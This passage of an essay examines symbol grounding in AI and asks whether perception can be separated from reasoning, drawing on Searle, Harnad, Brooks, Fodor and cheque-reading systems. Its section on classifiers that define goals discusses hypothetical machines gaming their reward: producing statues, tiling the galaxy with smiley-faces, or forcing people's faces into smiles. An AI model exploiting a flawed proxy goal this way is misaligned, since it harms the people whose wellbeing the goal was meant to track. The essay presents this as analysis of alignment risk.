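In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL that programmers give to parts of a program because of what they hope those parts will do. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his remedy, which is to call the program's main loop "G0034" and then try to convince someone that it implements part of understanding. Paine (2009), in a blog post named after McDermott's paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, notes that McDermott admitted making the same mistakes.

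Stored facts have the same weakness. A program of the time might record that happiness is a state of mind by linking the token HAPPINESS to the token STATE-OF-MIND. Renaming STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 doesn't change how the program works, but the fact now reads IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought looked "much more dubious". The essay *Truly Part of You* extends the test by replacing every name, which leaves G1071(G1072, G1073). Nobody could tell whether that was about happiness or hamburgers, and the program cannot restore the English names once they are deleted.

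The rule in the self-driving car would become "if G1 or G2, then G3". Nobody could work out from the rule alone what G1 stood for. But with the camera and the network attached, an engineer could watch which images raised the score for G1 and soon conclude that it stood for pedestrians. Because the names could be recovered, a learned front end passes this version of McDermott's test, though it is still the engineer who works out what G1 means.

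### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that a program could pass every outward test of understanding and still understand nothing. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man is served a burned hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story does not state this. Searle rejected the claim that such a program literally understands the story, a view he called "strong AI".

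Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for choosing which characters to hand out in response to others, purely by their shapes. Unknown to him, the batches are background knowledge about restaurants, a story and some questions, and the characters he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of the story. He argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks in the room.

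Some critics replied that the whole system, including the rulebook and the scraps of paper, understands Chinese even if the person does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

The "robot reply", which is closer to the idea of a perceptual front end, is to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, to connect its symbols to the world. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. He then imagined doing the computer's job inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's arms, but he has no way of knowing either and is still only following rules about the characters' shapes.

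This answer fits the car well. If Searle replaced the rule-based reasoner, he would receive a character for PEDESTRIAN, look up the rule and hand out the character for STOP, without ever seeing the street. He could also replace the network, because a person could do its arithmetic by hand. Searle made a similar point about a program that simulates a Chinese speaker's brain when he imagined a man reproducing the brain's pattern of activity with water pipes and valves. But he could not replace the camera by following rules, because the camera physically turns light into a signal. Harnad's proposal requires physical processes of this kind.

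Searle did not object to using computers as tools for studying the mind, and his argument does not imply that the car would drive badly. His argument depends on an intuition about what the person in the room would understand. People who think the whole system could understand do not share that intuition, and Searle's reply to them relies on it again.

### Harnad's route from images to symbols

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compares a purely symbolic program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more Chinese characters. A person who already speaks another language might eventually decipher it, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, but someone learning Chinese as a first language could never begin. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols can mean something to the system itself, and not only to the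 people who interpret them.

Harnad's solution builds up from the senses in four steps:

1. **Iconic representations.** The system keeps an analogue copy, or icon, of the pattern that an object casts on its senses, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. By laying one icon over another, it can judge whether two things look the same and how much they differ. Harnad calls this discrimination.
2. **Categorical representations.** Icons are too numerous, and blend into one another too smoothly, to show which things are horses. The system therefore filters them down to the features that reliably separate horses from whatever it might confuse them with, such as mules and donkeys. Some of these filters may be inborn, but it has to learn most of them.
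3. **Elementary names.** The system attaches an arbitrary name, "horse", to everything that passes the filter. This is identification.
4. **Composition.** The system combines names into descriptions of new categories, such as "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes". Someone who could recognise horses and stripes but had never seen a zebra could then identify one at first sight. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from the other two names.

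Harnad suggested a neural network for the second step. It would receive icons with feedback about their correct names and adjust its weights until it no longer confused the categories. He claimed only that some set of names must connect directly to the senses, and "horse" need not be one of them. The learned features can also be provisional. People who had only seen fool's gold could later find better tests for gold and keep using the same word for what they had been looking for all along.

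The car's front end covers roughly the second and third steps. Harnad called a set of names at that stage "an inert taxonomy", because reliably producing the word "horse" when a horse appears does not yet state that something is a horse. His two tests for meaning were that the system's symbols must combine systematically and that the system must be able to discriminate, identify and describe everything they refer to. A car that can only brake for pedestrians fails the second test.

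### Why Harnad rejected a separate reasoner

Harnad argued against putting a classifier in front of a rule-based reasoner, though his paper is easily misread as support for it because he joined a network to symbols. Many supporters of symbolic AI thought of reasoning as a self-contained module that needed only a connection to cameras and other devices. Harnad replied that finding the right connection was nearly the whole problem of cognition. If every entry in the Chinese dictionary were properly connected to the world, he wrote, "we'd hardly need" the definitions. He called the hope that symbolic and sensory approaches would meet somewhere in the middle "hopelessly modular".

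Harnad wanted a "dedicated" symbol system, in which the icons and learned features behind a name still limit what the system can do with it. In the car, they have no effect beyond the interface with the reasoner, which handles PEDESTRIAN exactly as it would any other token.

Harnad did not explain how the continuing influence would work. He knew of no formal analysis of such systems, and three years later, in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem* (Harnad, 1993), he still called this "the crucial question" about his design. The case against a separate reasoner was therefore philosophical, with no working alternative to compare such a reasoner with.

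In a footnote to the 1990 paper, Harnad wrote that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind and not for AI in general. If a purely symbolic program does everything its users want, they have no reason to demand that its symbols mean something to it. In the 1993 paper he granted that producing results that people find meaningful is "a reasonable goal for a builder of useful machines".

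He did suspect that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision, because he blamed ungrounded symbols for much of the brittleness of symbolic programs. His example was a program that answers questions about a scene sensibly until it turns out not to "know" that a phone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. He thought adding more facts would only link symbols to more symbols, as a dictionary defines words with other words. But even with a classifier that recognises phones perfectly, the system would still need to learn, or be given as a rule, that objects continue to exist when nobody is looking at them.

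### Can a new name inherit its grounding?

Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad, in *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*, tested the zebra step with small neural networks. They first presented the work in 1998. Each network had a "retina" of 49 units, which received simple images of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles, and six more units for names. Ten networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, went through three stages of training:

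1. They learned to sort 256 images by responding to each with the largest example of its shape.
2. They learned to produce the name of the shape as well, such as "circle".
3. With no image present, they learned to associate the name of each shape with a new name. "Circle" and "square" went with "symmetric", and "ellipse" and "rectangle" with "asymmetric".

In the test, the networks saw only the images. They had never received "symmetric" together with an image, so to use it correctly they had to get from the image to "circle" and from there to "symmetric". A control group of networks skipped the second stage, so it had never learned to connect shape names with images. A network passed if it correctly named at least half of the images of each kind.

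In a second experiment, the networks learned "horse", "turtle", "stripes" and "spots" from pictures of animals and textures. They then learned from names alone that a horse with stripes is a "zebra" and a turtle with spots is a "sportoise".

| Test of the new names | Networks that learned the basic names from images | Control networks |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes: networks that passed | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
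| Shapes: correct answers | 92% | 63% |
| Animals: networks that passed | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Animals: correct answers | 83% | 7% |

Most networks, then, could apply a name to pictures after learning it only from other names. The shape experiment is the weaker of the two because guessing between "symmetric" and "asymmetric" is right half the time. Cangelosi and colleagues also found that sorting the images had already made the networks' internal responses to circles and squares more alike, which gave even the control networks an advantage.

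The animal results are less clear-cut than they appear from the totals. Six of the ten control networks named the zebra correctly at least half the time. These six failed the test because they could not name the spotted turtle, perhaps because they gave the answer "zebra" for both pictures. The control networks averaged about 61 percent on zebras and 10 percent on turtles, which cannot be reconciled with the reported total of 7 percent. The trained networks still did much better overall, since eight of them named both animals.

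Cangelosi and colleagues called their model a "toy". It has no rule-based reasoner, because one small network with five intermediate units handled both the images and the associations between names. The experiments therefore support Harnad's integrated design more directly than a network that passes its labels to separate rules. A separate reasoner could derive ZEBRA from HORSE and STRIPES with a single rule, but Harnad objected that it would treat the result as just another token.

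### Who supplies the meanings?

The cognitive scientists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater doubted that networks were any better grounded than symbols. Harnad quotes them as saying that a network's internal states reflect the structure of its inputs but not the things in the world that those inputs represent. Many networks of the time, including Gallant's MACIE, received descriptions that people had already put into symbols.

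Harnad agreed with this criticism of networks that receive descriptions. He answered that the input has to come directly from the senses, so that the network's categories depend on the objects themselves. He also thought Christiansen and Chater were wrong to say the problem was that the same symbols can be interpreted in several ways, because even if only one interpretation were possible, it would still come from a person outside the system.

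Critics had also asked how a network that merely responds to patterns could be wrong. Harnad answered by imagining a world containing only edible mushrooms and similar-looking toadstools. A forager who eats a toadstool gets sick, and one who avoids an edible mushroom goes hungry. These consequences train the forager to tell the two apart without anyone providing labels. In new territory, the features that distinguished them may no longer do so, and the forager has to learn new ones.

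Most classifiers do not learn this way. The car's network learned from pictures that people had labelled PEDESTRIAN, so its feedback came from people who already knew what the word meant. If the network learned only from whether the car stopped correctly, it would not need those labels, but it could swap PEDESTRIAN and RED_LIGHT without changing when the car stopped. This is a simple case of a reasoning shortcut.

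In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi turned the worry about borrowed meanings into a strict test, which they call the "zero semantical commitment condition". A solution may neither assume that the system starts with meanings nor bring them in from outside. They reviewed eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's, and concluded that none met the condition. A classifier trained on human labels clearly fails it too. Cangelosi and colleagues acknowledged a similar gap in their experiment, because in real life the statements that taught the networks "symmetric" would have to come from someone who already knew.

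In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Luc Steels (2008) bases his claim on experiments in which artificial agents develop a shared language. In a colour guessing game, one agent names one of several colour samples and another has to pick the right sample. The agents adjust their words and colour categories according to the result. Their success rate rises as they play, although no person tells them which word goes with which colour.

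The game uses no human labels, but its designers still decided what counts as success. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, considers both approaches and argues that researchers need to reconsider the role of a system's goals in the problem. Müller also argues that nothing can meet Taddeo and Floridi's condition, including the solution they later proposed. If so, failing to meet the condition is not much of a criticism of any particular classifier.

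Much of this disagreement is about what standard a system must meet. Steels judges a system by whether it uses words successfully, while Taddeo and Floridi require that its meanings not depend on a designer at all. Harnad's standard was a robot with the full range of human verbal and physical abilities, but he denied that even this would prove that meaning was present. He wrote that "grounding does not equal meaning" and called the link between them a bet.

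### Language models and the dictionary

Large language models revived the question because they learn mainly from text. In 1990 Harnad argued that someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language would be no better off with the whole of Chinese literature than with a dictionary. Language models have since learned to use Chinese fluently from text. Their success weakens the claim that ungrounded symbols cause brittle performance, because models trained on text alone answer many common-sense questions that symbolic programs could not. It does not directly refute Harnad, because he was writing about learning what words mean, and the room in Searle's argument also produces perfect Chinese without understanding it.

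These models compute with vectors, long lists of numbers that stand for words and their contexts. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière asked in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) whether those vectors can be about anything in the world. They separated five ideas that researchers had called grounding, including connection to the senses and to other words. The central one, in their view, is referential grounding, in which an internal state refers to something in the world and can be right or wrong about it.

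Mollo and Millière argued that some language models can be grounded without a camera or a body. The text these models are trained on has causal links to the world because people wrote it in response to the world. Further training can then reward accurate answers, which gives the model's internal states the function of tracking facts. On this view, grounding depends on whether training selected a network's internal states for keeping track of things in the world, so a network that labels images is not grounded just because its input comes from a camera.

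The weak point is the source of the reward. If people rate a model's answers, training favours the answers they approve of, which may only sound right. The ratings also bring in human judgments about meaning, so they would fail Taddeo and Floridi's test just as labelled photographs do. Mollo and Millière can accept this because their account does not require a system to get its meanings without human help. Harnad's requirement of direct contact through the senses is harder to reconcile with their view.

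### When a classifier defines a goal

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed using a classifier to decide what an intelligent machine would want. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he rejected controlling such machines with laws, because laws are ambiguous and applying them takes judgment. He compared this to building intelligence from an expert system's rules, and wrote that it "doesn't work."

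Hibbard suggested giving the machines "unconditional love for all humans" instead. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more powerful machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Hibbard saw some of the dangers, and warned, for example, that a machine that maximised average happiness might benefit from the deaths of unhappy people.

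McDermott had complained about a HAPPINESS token that referred to nothing. Hibbard's classifier would make the token refer to something, but not necessarily to happiness. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) quotes a draft chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if a superintelligent machine had such a classifier hard-wired into it: "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?"

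Hibbard called this contradictory because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley-face from a human face, a distinction that even simple networks could learn. In a later email that Yudkowsky quoted in reply, Hibbard added that examples which "fail trivially" did not demonstrate a general problem.

Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, answered that telling two pictures apart is different from deciding which of them counts as a smile. This is close to Harnad's distinction between discrimination and identification. Suppose a machine is trained on pictures of smiles, frowns, cats and boats, and later encounters a molecular smiley-face. The training examples are consistent with counting it as a smile and also with excluding it. The machine may be able to distinguish the smiley-face from a human smile and still put both in the category it assigns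 value to.

This problem is general because there are so many possible categories. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels allows 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different pictures, and a category can include or exclude each of them. Any realistic set of examples fits a vast number of categories, and the one a network learns depends on how it generalises. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the story of the tank-detecting network, but admitted that he had never found its original source. The tanks appear on cloudy days in his version and on sunny days in Dreyfus's, which is another reason to treat the story as a legend.

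Hibbard was right that a network can learn to exclude smiley-faces. The designers would only have to add some to the training data, labelled as non-smiles. But this deals only with a case that somebody has thought of, like adding an exception to a rule. Counting possible categories, however, does not show how often a trained network learns a bad one. Networks often generalise in ways that people find natural, or they would be useless for recognising new photographs. Neither Hibbard nor Yudkowsky tested a system, so we can't tell from their exchange how large the risk is.

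A classifier's mistakes do more harm when its output defines a machine's goal than when the machine uses it only to perceive. A car that mistakes a statue for a pedestrian makes one unnecessary stop. A powerful machine rewarded for every PEDESTRIAN it detected could increase its reward by filling the streets with statues, if statues were easier to produce than pedestrians. It would search for cases its classifier got wrong, including ones its designers did not anticipate.

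Yudkowsky also argued that a perfect smile detector would not be enough. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so the design would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it could force people's faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard's full proposal also used voices and body language, and in 2004 he revised it so that people's expressions of agreement would help define happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could then mass-produce whatever its classifier labeled as a person agreeing.

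## Can perception be separated from reasoning?

Engineers can separate perception from reasoning in a machine. If the separation is strict, however, the front end has to describe its input before the reasoner has determined what is relevant, so it may discard information the reasoner needs. Engineers reduce this risk by passing on several scored descriptions, by letting the reasoner rerun the front end on the data, or by training the two parts together.

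The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that choosing how to describe a situation is the hard part of intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers and the cognitive scientists Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued that what people perceive depends on what they are thinking about, so a separate perception module could not supply the right description.

### Brooks and the bananas

Brooks's example was an old planning puzzle. A hungry person is in a room with a chair, and some bananas hang from the ceiling just out of reach. A child who saw a photograph of the room could suggest standing on the chair. But instead of a photograph, researchers gave planning programs symbols such as PERSON, CHAIR and BANANAS, and a few facts, for example that a person can stand on a chair.

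Real chairs also differ in size, strength, material and style. The researchers had left out these differences because they already knew which facts would solve the puzzle. In Brooks's view, they had done the difficult part themselves and left the program little to do but search. Brooks's *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) extends the complaint to the whole field, arguing that its conventions about the inputs and outputs of reasoning "cannot account for large aspects" of intelligence.

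Brooks built robots that worked without such descriptions. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) describes Herbert, which collected empty drink cans from desks at MIT. One small program steered Herbert towards anything shaped like a table, another turned it to face anything shaped like a can, and a third extended its arm whenever the wheels stopped. Each program responded to what its own sensors detected, including changes the others had caused, and the programs did not send each other messages.

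Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepted that a creature can do a surprising amount without concepts if its perception is tuned to the properties that matter for its tasks, but objected that there is a limit to what such a creature can do. The robot Herbert, for example, could not have planned to move a chair in order to reach something later.

A learned front end answers part of Brooks's objection, because a network can now find the chair in the photograph. But a person still has to put CHAIR on the list of symbols. If the room contains a sturdy crate instead, the reasoner needs a symbol such as CAN_BE_STOOD_ON, and the person who decides to include it has again done some of the thinking.

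### What BACON did not have to find out

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) criticised two well-known programs for starting from descriptions that people had written by hand. One was BACON, by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues, which rediscovered scientific laws in tables of numbers. It tried dividing one quantity by another if the two rose together, and multiplying them if one rose as the other fell.

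For the planets, it received each one's distance from the Sun, D, and the time it takes to complete an orbit, P. Here they are in multiples of the Earth's values:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON tries the ratio D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies these two terms to get D³/P². This value is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law.

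The arithmetic is easy once someone has supplied a table with these two columns and no others. Johannes Kepler had no such table when he began studying the planets, and he once tried to explain their distances by nesting regular solids inside one another. BACON therefore reproduced the last step of the discovery, but it did not work out which quantities to compare.

### Analogies between ready-made descriptions

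The other program was the Structure-Mapping Engine, or SME, which finds analogies. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, explains how it compares the solar system with an atom, given a list of logical statements about each:

1. SME pairs relations that have the same name. "The planet revolves around the sun" goes with "the electron revolves around the nucleus".
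2. It then pairs the things that play the same role in those relations, so the planet goes with the electron.
3. It combines the pairs into sets in which nothing has more than one partner.
4. It ranks the sets, preferring those whose relations form a connected system, for example because one causes another.

The method works only if the two descriptions already have the same form. Mitchell, who built a rival program with Hofstadter, uses the word "bridge" as an example. A programmer might describe the Golden Gate Bridge as a relation between three things: the bridge, San Francisco and Marin County. Joe Biden once called himself a "bridge" to a future generation of leaders, which the programmer might describe as a relation between only two things. SME would not pair these relations, although people understand the comparison immediately.

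Chalmers and colleagues argued that no single description could suit every comparison. Moson reproduces part of their discussion of DNA in *Chapter 4 Salient Sentences*. People may have one rich description of DNA in long-term memory, but different analogies draw on different parts of it. Comparing DNA to a zipper highlights the two strands that separate, while comparing it to a computer program highlights the information it stores. A front end that had to describe DNA before the comparison was chosen would have no basis for choosing which parts to include. Chalmers and colleagues concluded that perception cannot be separated from the rest of cognition "even in principle".

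Their alternative was to build the description and the analogy at the same time. Hofstadter and Mitchell's program Copycat did this with letter-string puzzles. If **abc** changes to **abd**, what should **ppqqrrss** change to? Someone who looks at single letters will change only the last one and answer **ppqqrrst**, while someone who notices that each pair plays the role of one letter in **abc** will answer **ppqqrrtt**.

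In a harder puzzle, Copycat had to decide what **xyz** should change to if **abc** changes to **abd**. The obvious rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but nothing comes after **z**. In some runs, this failed attempt at reasoning changed how Copycat perceived the string. The program looked at **xyz** again from the other end, matched the **a** at the start of **abc** with the **z** at the end of **xyz**, and changed **x** to the letter before it, giving **wyz**.

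### The reply from SME's builders

*Analogy just looks like high level perception* (Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, 1998) agrees that perception and reasoning affect each other but denies that this makes them inseparable. In its view, the two processes take turns. Perception builds a description, reasoning uses it, and the result can prompt perception to change the description.

Their example was Phineas, a program that used SME to learn about physics. In one case it received a description of how temperatures change when someone puts a hot brick into cold water. If its existing theories could not explain the behaviour, it looked for a similar case that they could explain, such as water flowing between two containers. SME matched the two, and Phineas used the match to propose a new theory in which heat flows from the brick to the water.

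Forbus and colleagues also argued that SME's descriptions usually contained irrelevant and misleading statements, and that other programs had written some of the descriptions. They noted that some of these descriptions were much larger than Copycat's. Copycat also depended on its designers, because a designer had to write in advance the small programs that do its perceiving, as Burns (1995) notes in a review of Hofstadter's *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*.

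A later system used SME to solve 56 of 60 problems from Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. But Mitchell points out that people had first divided the images into objects. A program then described the objects using a fixed list of properties and relations that its designers had chosen.

Having perception and reasoning take turns is a good answer to the claim that nobody can separate them, but it is a weaker defence of a front end that describes the scene only once, because Phineas had to revise its descriptions.

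### Describing one picture at a time

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tested a separate perception stage with models that process both images and text. Their visual puzzles require a model to find a rule that connects several example pictures and apply it to a new one. Normally the model gets all the pictures at once. In the two-stage version, a model first described each picture in words without seeing the others, and the reasoning stage then received these descriptions.

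| Puzzle set | Model | All pictures at once | Separate descriptions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC (small coloured grids) | GPT-4o | 8% | 20% |
| Bongard-LOGO (line drawings) | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE (which objects switch on a panel) | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

When GPT-4o, the stronger model, wrote the ACRE descriptions and LLaVA-1.5 did the reasoning, the score rose to 82.5 percent, compared with 93 percent for GPT-4o alone. Most of the difference between the two models on these puzzles therefore came from perception. The descriptions helped even though they were written without knowledge of the task. By the argument of Chalmers and colleagues, such descriptions should often leave out what matters.

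The test was less demanding of the front end than a strict interface would be, because the reasoning stage still received the pictures and could recover details missing from the descriptions. People can also recognise the objects in these puzzles at a glance. Wang and colleagues instructed the models to look for features such as objects, colours and shapes, so people had again made the choice that Brooks considered the hard part.

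### Fodor's separate input systems

The best-known defence of the separation is *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human perception and language depend on "input systems" that work largely on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine features of such systems. The most important is informational encapsulation, which means that a system cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind while it processes its input.

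The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines appear to differ in length because of the arrowheads at their ends. People who have measured the lines still see one as longer. They can use this knowledge when they reason about the lines, but it does not correct what they see.

Encapsulation also helps explain why perception is so fast, since a system that uses only a small part of what a person knows has less to search. In one experiment, people who saw a rapid series of pictures could match a picture to a description with 96 percent accuracy when each picture appeared for 167 milliseconds.

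The output of Fodor's input systems looks much like the symbols a perceptual front end would produce. It could include everyday concepts such as DOG and CHAIR, but not theoretical ones such as PROTON. His theory gives less support to the symbolic reasoner that would use this output. Fodor thought that the systems people use to form beliefs and make decisions are not modular, because almost anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant. Such systems are very different from a reasoner that can use only a fixed list of symbols and rules.

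### Do beliefs change what people perceive?

Some experiments suggest that human perception is less independent than Fodor claimed. Researchers replaced the first sound of a word with a cough or similar noise and played people sentences such as "The *eel is on the axle" and "The *eel is on the orange" (the asterisk marks the missing sound). Listeners heard "wheel" in the first sentence and "peel" in the second, so the choice seems to depend on what the sentence is about. A defender of Fodor could say that the language system fills gaps from its own dictionary, but that dictionary contains both words and so would not explain why listeners heard one rather than the other.

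Other results are easier to reconcile with Fodor. In the McGurk effect, people watch a video of someone saying "ga" while the sound "ba" plays, and they hear "da". This may only mean that speech perception is a single module that takes in both sight and sound. The Müller-Lyer illusion is weaker in some cultures than in others, which suggests that the surroundings people grow up in affect how they see, but not that beliefs change vision from moment to moment. Similarly, examples shape a trained front end during training, but after that the reasoner's conclusions may have no effect on it.

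Some apparent effects on perception are really effects on judgment. In one study, people adjusted a measuring tape to show how wide a doorway-like opening looked. The study reported that holding a long rod made openings look narrower. In 2014 the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl repeated the experiment but had people adjust a second opening to match the first. If the rod made openings look narrower, it should have affected both equally, and the effect should have disappeared. The effect remained, so the rod had probably changed people's answers rather than what they saw.

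The evidence suggests that perception is partly independent of reasoning but that context can influence it, at least in speech. Even if human perception were completely independent of reasoning, this would not prove that machines should work the same way, though it would show that an intelligent system can work that way.

### The letter between T and E

In a demonstration from the 1950s, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge showed that people read the same ambiguous shape as H in THE and as A in CAT. Suppose a machine's front end scores such a shape, between a T and an E, at 0.52 for A and 0.48 for H. If the front end can output only one letter for each shape, the result is TAE.

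Now suppose that it passes on both scores, and that the reasoner has a word list in which THE is 1,000 times as likely as TAE. The reasoner multiplies each score by how likely the word is:

P(H) = (0.48 × 1,000) / (0.48 × 1,000 + 0.52 × 1) = 480 / 480.52 ≈ 0.999

The probability of H is about 99.9 percent, although the front end gave A a slightly higher score. This calculation assumes that the scores depend only on the shape. If the front end had already learned which letters are common in English, the reasoner would count some of that knowledge twice.

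A reasoner that received only TAE could still guess that it was a mistake. Suppose it knows that THE is 1,000 times as common as TAE, and that the front end misreads H as A 1 percent of the time and reads A correctly 99 percent of the time. The odds in favour of THE are then 0.01 × 1,000 to 0.99, or about ten to one, so the reasoner would change TAE to THE.

The trouble is that it would do this every time, even when the letter was clearly an A:

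| Shape | Score for A | Score for H | Letters after committing | Probability of H if the scores are passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.52 | 0.48 | TAE | 99.9% |
| Clear A | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | TAE | 9% |

The scores let the reasoner correct the ambiguous letter and leave the clear one alone, since the clear one might be part of someone's initials. Without the scores, the two cases look identical, so no rule can treat them differently.

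### The data processing inequality

Information theory has a general version of this point, called the data processing inequality. Let S be what is really in front of the camera, X the image and C the symbols that the front end computes from the image alone. Then

I(S; C) ≤ I(S; X)

Here I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The symbols cannot contain more information about the scene than the image did, and reasoning about the symbols alone cannot recover what the front end discarded.

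The inequality does not prove that a separate front end must perform worse, because discarding information does no harm if the task does not need it. A self-driving car can stop for a pedestrian without recording the colour of their coat. The inequality also applies to every layer of a network trained from raw input to final output, since each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output.

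A perceptual front end does not prevent the reasoner from adding its own knowledge. For example, the word list that turned TAE into THE did not come from the image. And if the reasoner can have the front end re-examine the input, as happened in HEARSAY-II and to some extent in the sonar system SIAP, the first set of symbols no longer limits what the reasoner can infer.

The inequality does show that the choice of interface matters. A designer who replaces scores with single labels has to be confident that the reasoner will never need the information the labels leave out.

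### A cheque reader that delayed its decisions

One of the most successful early systems to avoid premature decisions read the amounts on bank cheques. Yann LeCun, Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner described it in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), by which time it was reading several million cheques a day. It worked in five steps:

1. A program marked several areas of the cheque that might contain the amount.
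2. Another cut the ink in each area into small pieces and listed different ways of grouping them into characters.
3. A neural network scored each group as every possible character, and also as a group that was not a character at all.
4. A grammar of valid amounts removed any sequence that could not be a sum of money.
5. A search chose the remaining sequence with the lowest total penalty, where a higher penalty meant a less likely reading.

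Suppose a stray mark follows the amount 3.45 on a cheque. Reading the mark as a 1 might give 3.451 a penalty of 0.9, while ignoring it might give 3.45 a penalty of 1.4. A front end that had to choose one reading would output 3.451 because its penalty is lower. The cheque reader kept both readings until the grammar ruled out amounts with three digits after the point.

The parts could also learn together. LeCun and colleagues first trained the network on separate characters and set other parts by hand. They then trained the whole system on images of cheques labelled only with the correct amount. Training compared the penalty for the correct amount with the combined penalty for all the candidate amounts, and used backpropagation to make the correct amount more likely. Nobody had to mark where each character began and ended, whereas people had done this for the speech sounds in HEARSAY-II.

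On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the system read 82 percent correctly, got 1 percent wrong and rejected 17 percent, which a person would then have to read. The previous system also got 1 percent wrong but read only 68 percent correctly. Joint training may account for little of the improvement, because LeCun and colleagues trained only a small subset of the parameters this way and did not measure its effect separately.

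### How much of the division is left?

The cheque reader kept the most useful part of the original plan, an explicit grammar that an engineer could read, check or replace with one for a different format. The network still passed on characters that people could recognise, but it now passed on a large collection of alternatives, each with a penalty, instead of a single string.

Joint training further weakens the division between perception and reasoning. A network trained with one grammar may produce scores that are less suitable for another, and its accuracy on individual characters becomes a poorer guide to the whole system's performance. The same method can train a network through logical rules, but the network may then also learn the wrong meanings for its symbols.

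Feedback has different drawbacks. An engineer can no longer test the front end once on a fixed set of images, because what it searches for depends on the reasoner's current hypothesis. A wrong hypothesis can also make the front end report supporting evidence that is not there, as the sonar team warned.

None of these methods determines which symbols to use. The cheque reader could delay its decision between a 1 and a stray mark because its designers had included both possibilities. Brooks's objection mattered little for cheques because banks had already settled which characters could appear in an amount, but the designers of a self-driving car have no such list of what could appear on the street.

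## What changes when the network is trained through the rules?

When the rules take part in training, the network can learn its symbols from final answers, so nobody has to label them by hand. For example, a digit reader can learn from pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. But the network can also reach right answers from wrong symbols. A car trained this way can report a red light whenever a pedestrian appears and still stop when it should.

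Labels take a lot of work to produce, because someone has to mark the pedestrians in every training picture for a self-driving car. Final answers are often much easier to collect, since a recording of a human driver already shows when the car stopped.

### Front ends trained on their own

The game-playing program that Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan described in 2016 needed no labels, but its symbolic half did not help train the network. The network learned to compress and rebuild pictures of the game. The program then sorted the objects it found into types by their visual features, and the symbolic half learned from rewards which types to collect. Marconato and colleagues point out that symbols found in this way have no predefined meaning, which can make the program's behaviour hard to interpret. For the same reason, nobody could have written rules about these symbols in advance.

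In *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) relied on labels instead. Their system, NS-VQA, answered questions about CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. One network turned each picture into a table listing every object's shape, colour, size, material and position. A second network turned the question into a short program, such as "find the cylinders, keep the red ones, count them". Ordinary code then ran the program on the table.

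NS-VQA's first network learned from about 4,000 labelled pictures. The second learned from 270 questions paired with correct programs, and then from questions paired only with answers. The system answered 99.8 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with about 93 percent for people. Its design follows the front-end plan almost exactly. But the software that draws CLEVR's pictures also labels them perfectly, and photographs of real streets don't come with such labels.

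### Learning digits from their sums

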